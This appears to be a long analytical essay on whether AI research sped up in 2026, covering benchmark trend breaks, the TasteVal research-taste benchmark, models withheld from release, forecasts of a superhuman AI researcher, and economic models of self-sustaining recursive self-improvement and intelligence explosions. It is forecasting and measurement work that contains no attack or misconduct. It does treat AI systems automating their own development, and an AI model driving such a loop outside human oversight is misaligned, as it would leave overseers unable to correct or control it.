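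His argument depends on how quickly agents learn to do that connecting work. Only people used to review code, for instance, but agents can now do some of it. If agents also become good at the slowest steps, a small further improvement could raise output a lot. In the release example, doubling the speed of everything except coding would raise output from 1.3 to about 2.2 times the original level, far more than any further gain in coding speed could.

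Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them, because agents are good at troubleshooting the company's systems. In August, researchers who ran experiments ran more of them per person than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. Computing power had also grown, so agents may not be the only cause. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and computing power to become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear.

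Choosing what to try is one of the tasks people have kept. According to Infobae, researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of these researchers had developed ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex, and one said his idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These recollections are as fallible as estimates of speed, but they suggest that by the autumn agents had only begun to contribute to the choice of ideas.

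A laboratory's final product is a better model, but the pace at which OpenAI's models improve has so far risen much less than its use of agents. Frontier progress on the company's internal version of the Epoch index has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. This small difference is partly due to the different versions of the index, since OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version. But most of the growth in agent use came after May 2026, and experiments that agents helped with in the summer may not affect a finished model until months later.

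## How soon can a change of pace be recognised?

When AI research speeds up, the effect takes months to appear in a finished model, and one unusually good model isn't enough to show that the trend has changed. In the spring of 2026, people who followed AI closely had about two months of results from which to judge whether progress was accelerating. Their judgements can now be checked against later events.

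### The jump of April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, the company fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of eight earlier record models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which put the model about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the line, which is within the normal scatter.

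The two results are compatible, because Mythos Preview was probably much larger. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much, which suggests it was about five times the size. But an observer in April had one result that suggested an acceleration and another, from a newer model, that did not.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump: chance or catching up, an unusually large one-time increase in training compute, general agentic skill, and AI-assisted research. He thought chance, catching up and extra compute were the most plausible, but did not rule out any of the four.

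Chance alone is unlikely to explain the estimated speed-up, because it grew as newer models came in. Catching up explains more, since a company that catches up with its rivals rises far above its own trend line but lands close to everyone else's. Outsiders put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, where the industry's trend line stood at a little over 159 in early April. Todd suspected that the two indices disagreed because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tests, but one of his readers replied that the outside estimate was a conversion of Anthropic's own scores. If so, the tests were the same and only the trend line used for comparison differed.

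METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the year's acceleration. Part of Mythos Preview's lead may still have come from its size, which would fit the ordinary result for the smaller Opus 4.7.

The argument from general agentic skill is that planning and self-correction are the same skills whether a task takes weeks or months. A model that learns them on shorter tasks should soon manage longer ones too, so its time horizon would grow ever faster. A reader objected that a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project of a million lines of code. Nobody has tested this argument properly, because the longest tasks in METR's suite took people about 30 hours.

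Todd used a short calculation to reject AI-assisted research as the cause of the jump. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average, but he preferred an estimate of 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Because research also needs computing power, that would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, whereas the jump implied a pace about three times as fast. The staff also had weaker models to work with while they were building Mythos Preview. Anthropic's interviews support him on Mythos Preview, although METR thinks AI had become the main cause of the company's speed-up by October.

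### What happened to the warning signs

Todd also named five signs to watch over the following three months. The table shows what happened to four of them.

| Sign | What followed |
|---|---|
| Would Mythos Preview reach an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours? | It reached about 4 hours |
| Would the next big releases be above trend on Epoch AI's index? | GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra were 0.5 to 1.7 points above it |
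| Would Anthropic's revenue keep growing tenfold a year? | It slowed to a 4.4-fold annual pace in the third quarter, then surged in October |
| Would there be better estimates of how much AI helps researchers? | Kwa put the gain in a researcher's output above twofold in July, and METR published its assessment in November |

The time horizon fell short of the forecast but was still well above trend. By Todd's figures, Opus 4.6 had managed one-hour tasks at 80% reliability two months earlier. A doubling time of four months implies about 1.4 hours for its successor, and even a result of three hours would have been twice that. The new releases were all above the trend line, as expected if progress were accelerating, but by less than the uncertainty in each score.

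Estimates of how much AI helps researchers improved slowly. In one early survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its harness. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. But METR gives such surveys little weight, and some of Kwa's colleagues dispute his estimate.

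The fifth sign was the price of computing power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten GPT-5-level agents. If agents could fully replace office workers who earn $50 an hour, companies would bid up the rental price. Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but then rose by 30% in four months. A further rise could mean that agents had become more capable, or just that more people had started using the existing ones. Todd recognised this ambiguity when he named Claude Code as a possible cause.

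None of these signs was conclusive within three months. The most informative estimate came in November, seven months after the jump, and required access to Anthropic's internal data.

### Why half a year of results is so little

How long the wait has to be depends on how much individual models scatter around the trend. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year and the models lie above or below the line with a standard deviation of 2 points. That is realistic for Epoch AI's index, where the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.5 points wide. Suppose also that a new model comes out every six weeks. To check for a new pace, an analyst fits a line to the models released since the suspected break. The standard error of its slope, the typical size of the error caused by scatter, is

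standard error = *s* / √Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²

where *s* is the scatter, *tᵢ* is each model's release date in years, and *t̄* is the average date. For five models spread evenly over six months, the sum under the root is about 0.156. Its square root is 0.395, so the standard error is 2 / 0.395, or about 5 points a year. Nine models over a full year have a sum of 0.94, which reduces the standard error to about 2.

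In the table, which extends the calculation, a rise counts as clear if the new slope exceeds the old one by two standard errors. The last column gives the slope an analyst would measure if the pace never changed but every model from the third onwards was 5.8 points higher, as Mythos Preview was.

| Time covered | Models | Standard error, points a year | Smallest clear rise in pace | Measured slope after a one-time jump |
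|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 11 | 2.6-fold | 37 |
| 6 months | 5 | 5 | 1.7-fold | 28 |
| 12 months | 9 | 2 | 1.3-fold | 19 |
| 24 months | 17 | 0.8 | 1.1-fold | 16 |

A doubled pace should therefore be visible after about six months, and a 25% increase after a little over a year. But after six months, a one-time jump also gives a slope of 28 points a year, twice the true pace. The two can be distinguished only with scores from later models, which will keep rising further above the old line if the pace has doubled and run parallel to it if there was only a jump.

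More frequent releases help less than a longer period of observation. Nine models within six months would give a standard error of about 4, compared with 2 for nine models over a year. This is because a slope is a change divided by a length of time, so over a short period even a small error in a score changes the slope a lot.

The real wait is likely to be longer than the table shows, because the calculation assumes that the old pace is known exactly and that the errors are independent. Models are tested on the same benchmarks, so one faulty or leaked test can shift several scores in the same direction.

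The speed-up of 2024, which Epoch AI dates to April, took many months to recognise. According to Ho and colleagues, extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. METR's first hint of faster growth in time horizons, in March 2025, was based on only six models. Epoch AI's detailed analysis of the speed-up used data up to December 2025, 20 months after the estimated date.

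### The danger of choosing the date afterwards

In Anthropic's calculations for Mythos Preview, the estimated acceleration depends heavily on where the analyst places the break. If the new trend starts at Opus 4.5, the pace rises about 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, compared with 4.3-fold if it starts at Opus 4.6. Both estimates use the same scores, and the two models came out less than three months apart.

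An analyst who looks at the chart before choosing a date will tend to pick the date with the most striking result. Often, by chance, the models just before that date scored low and those just after it scored high. The analyst then counts part of this random variation as a change of pace.

Standard significance tests don't allow for a search over possible dates. If the analyst fixes the date in advance, a test with a 5% error rate gives a false alarm once in 20 trials. If the analyst tries ten dates and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

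The same problem arises when people choose what to measure. Observers in 2026 followed dozens of benchmarks as well as revenue, commits and chip prices. Even if progress had been steady, some of these would have turned upwards in any given quarter, and people shared the charts that did.

One remedy is to state in advance what would count as evidence, as Todd did with his five signs. Another is to judge a trend by how well it predicts later results, as Epoch AI did when it compared growth curves in April. An analyst can also repeat the whole search for a break on artificial data that has none, to see how often chance alone produces an apparent break as impressive as the one found in the real data.

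### A test with artificial data

Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rose at a steady pace until a set date and faster afterwards, and benchmarks that became harder at a constant rate. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The program estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone, searched for a break in the trend, and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the new slope to the old one exceeded a threshold.

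With moderate scatter, it detected a doubling within two to three months. Scatter mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. When they increased it from half the standard amount to four times that amount, detection took about four times as long. Detection was also faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter did. The second situation is closer to 2026, when the evidence for a change came mainly from one company.

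Several assumptions make this result optimistic. In the example that Ho and colleagues describe, the scatter corresponds to about 1.2 points on the published index, while Epoch AI's intervals for recent models suggest nearly 2. The simulations had 40 to 120 models a year, with every score available immediately, but testers may take weeks to publish results for a new model, and some never publish them. The artificial errors followed a bell curve, but the real errors failed three of four statistical tests for that shape. The simulated pace changed on a single day and stayed at its new level, so the program did not have to distinguish a lasting change from a one-time jump.

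Even under these conditions, false alarms were common. When progress was steady, the program still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the scatter and the length of the record. If one in ten of the periods examined contained a real doubling and the program detected all of them, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct at the average false-alarm rate. If half the periods contained a real doubling, about 72% would be correct. An alarm is therefore much more convincing when other evidence already points to an acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible changes for closer study.

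A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. The threshold for the historical data was a twofold rise, so the 1.95-fold rise of 2024, the best-documented acceleration, did not count as a detection.

### A sharp break in research skill

The most striking break reported in 2026 is in how well models design AI experiments and interpret the results, a narrower ability measured by *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). These skills are part of what researchers call *research taste*. Research taste also includes choosing problems worth solving, which the benchmark doesn't test because it gives models the problem.

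TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data, adapting an existing model, or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only describes experiments in words. A separate agent, which always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results, so differences in the tested models' programming skill should matter little. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours in total.

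For comparison, the researchers recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent four to 16 hours reading up on their subject, then attempted the tasks using the same coding agent as the models, with the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, attempted each task six times, though two of them refused one of the tasks.

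The main result is the *compute multiplier*, which is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Many older models were too weak for a direct comparison with the expert, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared them with GPT-4 and converted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

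The researchers then searched for a break by fitting separate trends before and after each release date that had at least three models on each side. The best fit put the break at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and has doubled every 3.0 months since. Because testing many dates can turn up an apparent break by chance, they repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series without a break. Fewer than one in 1,000 produced an equally strong result.

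The date of the change is much less certain than the change itself. When the researchers resampled the tasks and runs, the search selected 11 December in only 48% of cases and usually selected a nearby release in the rest. Allowing the date to vary gives an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the recent doubling time. Fixing the date would narrow this to 2.3 to 4.8 months, which overstates the precision.

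The earlier pace is also poorly known, because the estimate depends on six models released over two and a half years. The interval for its doubling time runs from 6.6 to 54 months. The multipliers for a single model often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a different set of eight tasks could give quite different values. Still, the recent doubling time hardly changed when the researchers varied their method. When they left out the two newest models, a break still appeared in 82% of the resampled data.

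### Why the final scores do not accelerate

The same runs give a second measure, the quality of the final result regardless of how long it took. A very simple solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. These scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, without a significant break.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
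| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose ninefold and the final score rose about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, a period of just over nine months, the multiplier rose another eightfold, but the final score rose only 1.6-fold.

Both trends can be correct because research has diminishing returns. Early experiments bring large improvements, while later ones need much more computing for a small gain. So as a model approaches the expert's best result, each small increase in its final score corresponds to a large saving in computing time.

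Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.25 after 2.5 hours, 0.50 after 5 hours, 0.70 after 10, 0.87 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that scores 0.50 after 40 hours has done what the expert did in 5, so its multiplier is one eighth. The last column shows how long each doubling of the multiplier takes if final scores keep doubling every 14.6 months.

| Model's final score | Hours the expert needed for that score | Compute multiplier | Months since the previous row |
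|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1/16 | |
| 0.50 | 5 | 1/8 | 14.6 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 1/4 | 7.1 |
| 0.87 | 20 | 1/2 | 4.6 |
| 1.00 | 40 | 1 | 2.9 |

The multiplier's doubling time falls from more than 14 months to about three, even though the models' results improve at a constant rate. Nothing changes on any particular date in this example, but the search would probably still find a break, because two straight lines fit a bend better than one. The expert's curve is invented, so the example doesn't prove that the break in TasteVal arose this way, but it shows that a break in the multiplier can appear without a sudden change in the models.

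Jaffe and Sherburn's plot of the multiplier against each model's score on Epoch AI's index also points in the same direction. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. If general capability had simply started to improve faster, models would have moved along the same line more quickly. The relationship between general capability and this skill must have changed, either because of diminishing returns or because developers began to train models more heavily for research.

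The faster growth of the multiplier may matter to a laboratory that is short of chips, since it gains a great deal from a model that reaches the same result with half the experiments. Someone who wants to know how good the resulting AI systems are will care more about the final scores. No break was established in those scores, but one can't be ruled out. The search found its strongest candidate on the same date, but a result as strong would appear by chance in 12% of series without a break.

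Models have also improved steadily on a third measure, predicting the results of 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs. Their errors have fallen at a roughly constant rate since GPT-4 Turbo, and the models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction.

Two further results limit how far the multiplier applies to AI research in general. None of the 540 submissions that the researchers classified contained a truly new method, though the human experts didn't invent any either. The tasks also have a clear score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 fell by half or more. The two drops were similar, so there is no sign that models improve more slowly when the rule is withheld, but two models are too few to be sure.

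### Models missing from the public record

TasteVal and Epoch AI's index date models by their public release, but in 2026 the best existing model was often not public. The first Claude model to appear among the main records on Epoch AI's index that year was Fable 5, in June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the unreleased Model 2 in July, but outsiders first learned how much such models affected the trend in November, from METR's assessment.

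A delay between training and release makes the public record late, but it distorts the record's slope only if the delay changes. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by 15 points a year and the developer releases each model after a delay. The table shows how much the public record would rise in a year.

| Internal pace | Delay before release | Public gain in the year |
|---|---|---|
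| 15 points a year | stays at 3 months | 15 points |
| 15 points a year | grows from 3 to 6 months | 11 points |
| 15 points a year | shrinks from 6 to 3 months | 19 points |
| Doubles to 30 at the start of the year | stays at 3 months | 26 points |
| Doubles to 30 at the start of the year | grows from 3 to 6 months | 19 points |

A developer that keeps a steady pace but releases its models sooner and one that doubles its pace but holds its models back longer both gain 19 points in public. An outsider who sees only the index could not tell which is which. The second developer's doubling looks like an increase of only a quarter, which takes more than a year to establish even with regular releases.

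Withheld models can also make progress look more uneven than it is. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The public record therefore shows the gains of both versions at once, which would look like a pause followed by a jump even if the company's models had improved steadily.

Developers also paused some of their training in 2026. A training pause slows the real frontier, while a cancelled launch slows only the public one, but both look like a plateau from outside. Short pauses are too brief to detect. At 15 points a year, two weeks without progress means about 0.6 points of lost progress, far less than the scatter between models. A pause of several months would be visible, and so would a burst of releases after it, which could be mistaken for an acceleration.

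Adding internal models to the record solves part of the problem, but a fair comparison also requires internal models from earlier years. METR's data included one from 2022, but a single model is not enough to work out how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public releases in each year.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argues that reviewers with more access see more clearly, and refers to Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators at the company. These evaluators could see a model's scores when its training ends instead of months later, but the public would learn of a change sooner only if the company let them publish their findings.

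## How have forecasters read the evidence?

Within days of METR's assessment of Anthropic, some forecasters moved up their predicted dates for AI that can replace human researchers by years. Others accepted many of the findings but drew much weaker conclusions. They disagree less about how fast models improved in 2026 than about whether faster research will keep speeding itself up and whether AI that excels at AI research will also master other work.

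### Different milestones, different dates

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence in 2027. The group forecasts three milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI that such a company would prefer, working without humans, to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

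In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now considered it likely to arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asks them when AI will outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks about two other milestones. Its "weakly general" AI has to pass a Turing test and several other tests. Its "first general AI system" also has to control a robot that assembles a model car.

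| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals | Median 2047 |
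| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals | Median 2050 |

Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. An AI that beats the top experts at almost everything is at least as hard to build as one that beats 90% of professionals. Yet the AI Futures Project gives the first roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, about two decades earlier than the institute's medians for the second. Different assumptions also matter. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, while the institute's medians assume that the milestone arrives before 2100. The institute's survey and the Metaculus figures predate METR's assessment, so they don't show how those forecasters read it.

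On one of the Metaculus questions, the median moved later while benchmark records kept rising. A median can move later just because time passes without the event, even if forecasters learn nothing else. For example, if a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely at any time in the next four years, the median is two years away. If a year passes without the event, three years remain, and the median is now two and a half years after the original forecast.

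### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

The AI Futures Project had already shortened its timelines once in 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his median for the arrival of the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated the arrival date by extrapolating time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They trusted uplift most, because nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder needs.

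Their simple version of the method subtracts 1 from the uplift to get the speed that AI adds, and assumes that this added speed doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The added speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The next table changes only the starting point.

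| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

Kokotajlo took an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lower limit, based on METR's repeated trial with open-source developers, and Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April. The forecast therefore shifts by two and a half years depending on how much agents are assumed to help today, even if everyone agrees on the trend.

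In November, the group started from METR's figures, which imply that AI had increased Anthropic's pace 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and the median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher in those was February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

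Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extended the recent improvement in research taste, another Anthropic's automation ratings, and a third staff reports of uplift. Several rely on METR's assessment or Anthropic's internal data, so an error in either source could shift many of the dates at once.

The surprise can support two opposite conclusions. If the August model was reliable, its low odds were a reason to doubt the 1.7-fold estimate. For example, if METR is three times as likely to report so large an effect when it is real as when it is not, a prior chance of 4% rises only to 11%. But a model whose forecast was so far off may be wrong, in which case its 4% should carry little weight. thezvi takes this view and argues that the companies' own statements should have changed forecasters' minds months earlier. Lifland and colleagues also blame their model, although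 they could not determine which part of it was wrong.

Their 2027 forecast depends on METR's estimate being roughly right and on the speed-up continuing. The case for 2027 would be much weaker if Anthropic's new models returned to the old rate of improvement in the first half of 2027, or if fuller data showed that most of the speed-up came from computing power for experiments.

### How earlier forecasts did

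In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with about 18 months of results. His comparison included LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
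| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most panel members on both benchmarks but still far too cautious. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute also concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating benchmark progress.

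Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Todd himself had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

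Company leaders tended to be only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon test this rule. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company with making a prediction at all, but says the prediction is unlikely to come true.

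In February, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), estimating that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. An indicator predicted to rise by 20 points would typically have risen by 13. The figure depends on how they weight the predictions. Grouping them by category gave between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave an average of 75%. With more data, they raised the overall estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

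The measures behind this average varied widely. Revenue at the leading companies started below the scenario's path and later passed it. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario. But in early 2026, the group put AI's speed-up of research at only 17% of what the scenario predicted. By November, it judged that speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Part of this reversal may be real, but the early figure was the group's own estimate and the later one came from METR, so they don't form a single series.

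Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, but METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, its contribution would be about 1.2-fold, which is within Greenblatt's range. His forecast is probably too low, but METR's evidence doesn't rule it out.

### Why the same forecasters can be too slow and too fast

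Most forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, but many of them correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. *AI 2027* overestimated early gains in research speed, and Naam finds that the scenario overstated by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks that agents can handle. Forecasters can therefore underestimate benchmark scores and still overestimate practical effects.

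Todd attributes part of his benchmark error to thinking in percentage points. Suppose a model starts with a 2% chance of solving a problem and the odds double every three months. After a year it scores about 25%, a gain of 23 points. A forecaster who adds another 23 points for the next year predicts 48%, but the model would score 84%. Todd had also forecast a pace about halfway between the trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and the faster one continued.

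Practical effects depend on kinds of task outside METR's suite. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's suite. The author had expected it to be about four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. A model with a four-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of 80 hours on the easily checked tasks and 80 minutes to two hours on company work.

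A forecaster who uses a single horizon for all three will be wrong about at least two of them. Developers can train models at scale on tasks that are easy to check, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks, so forecasts of benchmark scores come out too low. If forecasters then raise their expectations for ordinary work by the same amount, their forecasts for that work will be too high. Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing quickly, but the author does not think the gap between METR's suite and company work is.

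### Will the acceleration feed itself?

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress within the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Ajeya Cotra, in a comment that Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". An extrapolation of this kind is not yet a forecast. As thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, makes clear, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing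 close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. In a note on METR's website (2026), two researchers blame much of the confusion on competing definitions of recursive self-improvement. Their earlier paper with seven other economists, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), focuses on whether an acceleration is *self-sustaining*, a more precisely defined condition in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

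They follow the feedback loop through one full round. Better models add to research effort, the extra effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better models. The acceleration sustains itself if

*return to research* × *extra effort per unit of capability* × *extra capability per unit of efficiency* > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. For the last factor, the paper uses Epoch AI's index, on which a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. A full point therefore requires a gain of about 15%. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if each point of capability raises research effort by at least 15%.

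The economists then estimate how much each point has recently added to productivity. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because the staff probably overestimated their gains and because labour is only one part of research.

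At 9%, one extra point of capability eventually leads to another 0.56 points, which lead to 0.32 more, and so on. AI amplifies progress, but each round adds less than the one before, so the total approaches 2.3 points. At 15%, every point would lead to another full point.

The result is sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other numbers unchanged, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But a tenfold improvement would by itself raise Epoch AI's index by 15 points a year, about as much as it has risen, leaving no room for any contribution from larger training runs. The lower threshold is therefore hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation.

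METR's later estimate allows a rough check. By the paper's figures, better algorithms account for about two fifths of normal progress. To raise Anthropic's overall pace 1.7-fold through algorithms alone, AI would have to make algorithms improve about 2.7 times as fast. If research effort rose by the same factor while Anthropic's models gained about 29 points, it rose 3% to 4% per point. If the whole rise came in the last six months, it was about 7% per point. If doubling the effort also makes algorithms improve only 1.4 times as fast, effort must have risen more, by as much as 14% per point, which is just below the threshold.

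METR's estimate does not by itself show that progress has become self-sustaining, but it doesn't safely rule this out either. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is still too weak, but they expect the effect of each point to grow and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They would be wrong about the loop if AI doubled a company's total research effort while its models gained fewer than about 4.5 points. To check this, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents.

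### Limits to a self-sustaining acceleration

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still require half as much computing power as before. Progress would speed up only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

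*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines another limit, the *generation time*, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Suppose each round takes three months, and four successive rounds improve AI by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, it is 1,024 times as capable. This is faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at every date. Capability could become infinite at a particular date only if the rounds shrank rapidly towards zero, for example from six months to three, then to six weeks and so on. Training runs and experiments take time, which makes this extreme outcome harder to reach than some economic models suggest. Very rapid progress could still happen without it.

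The AI Futures Project treats the later step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at everything, as one more research problem. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the obstacle may lie outside AI research, for example in collecting data on other kinds of work. METR's assessment covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives no reason to revise either view.

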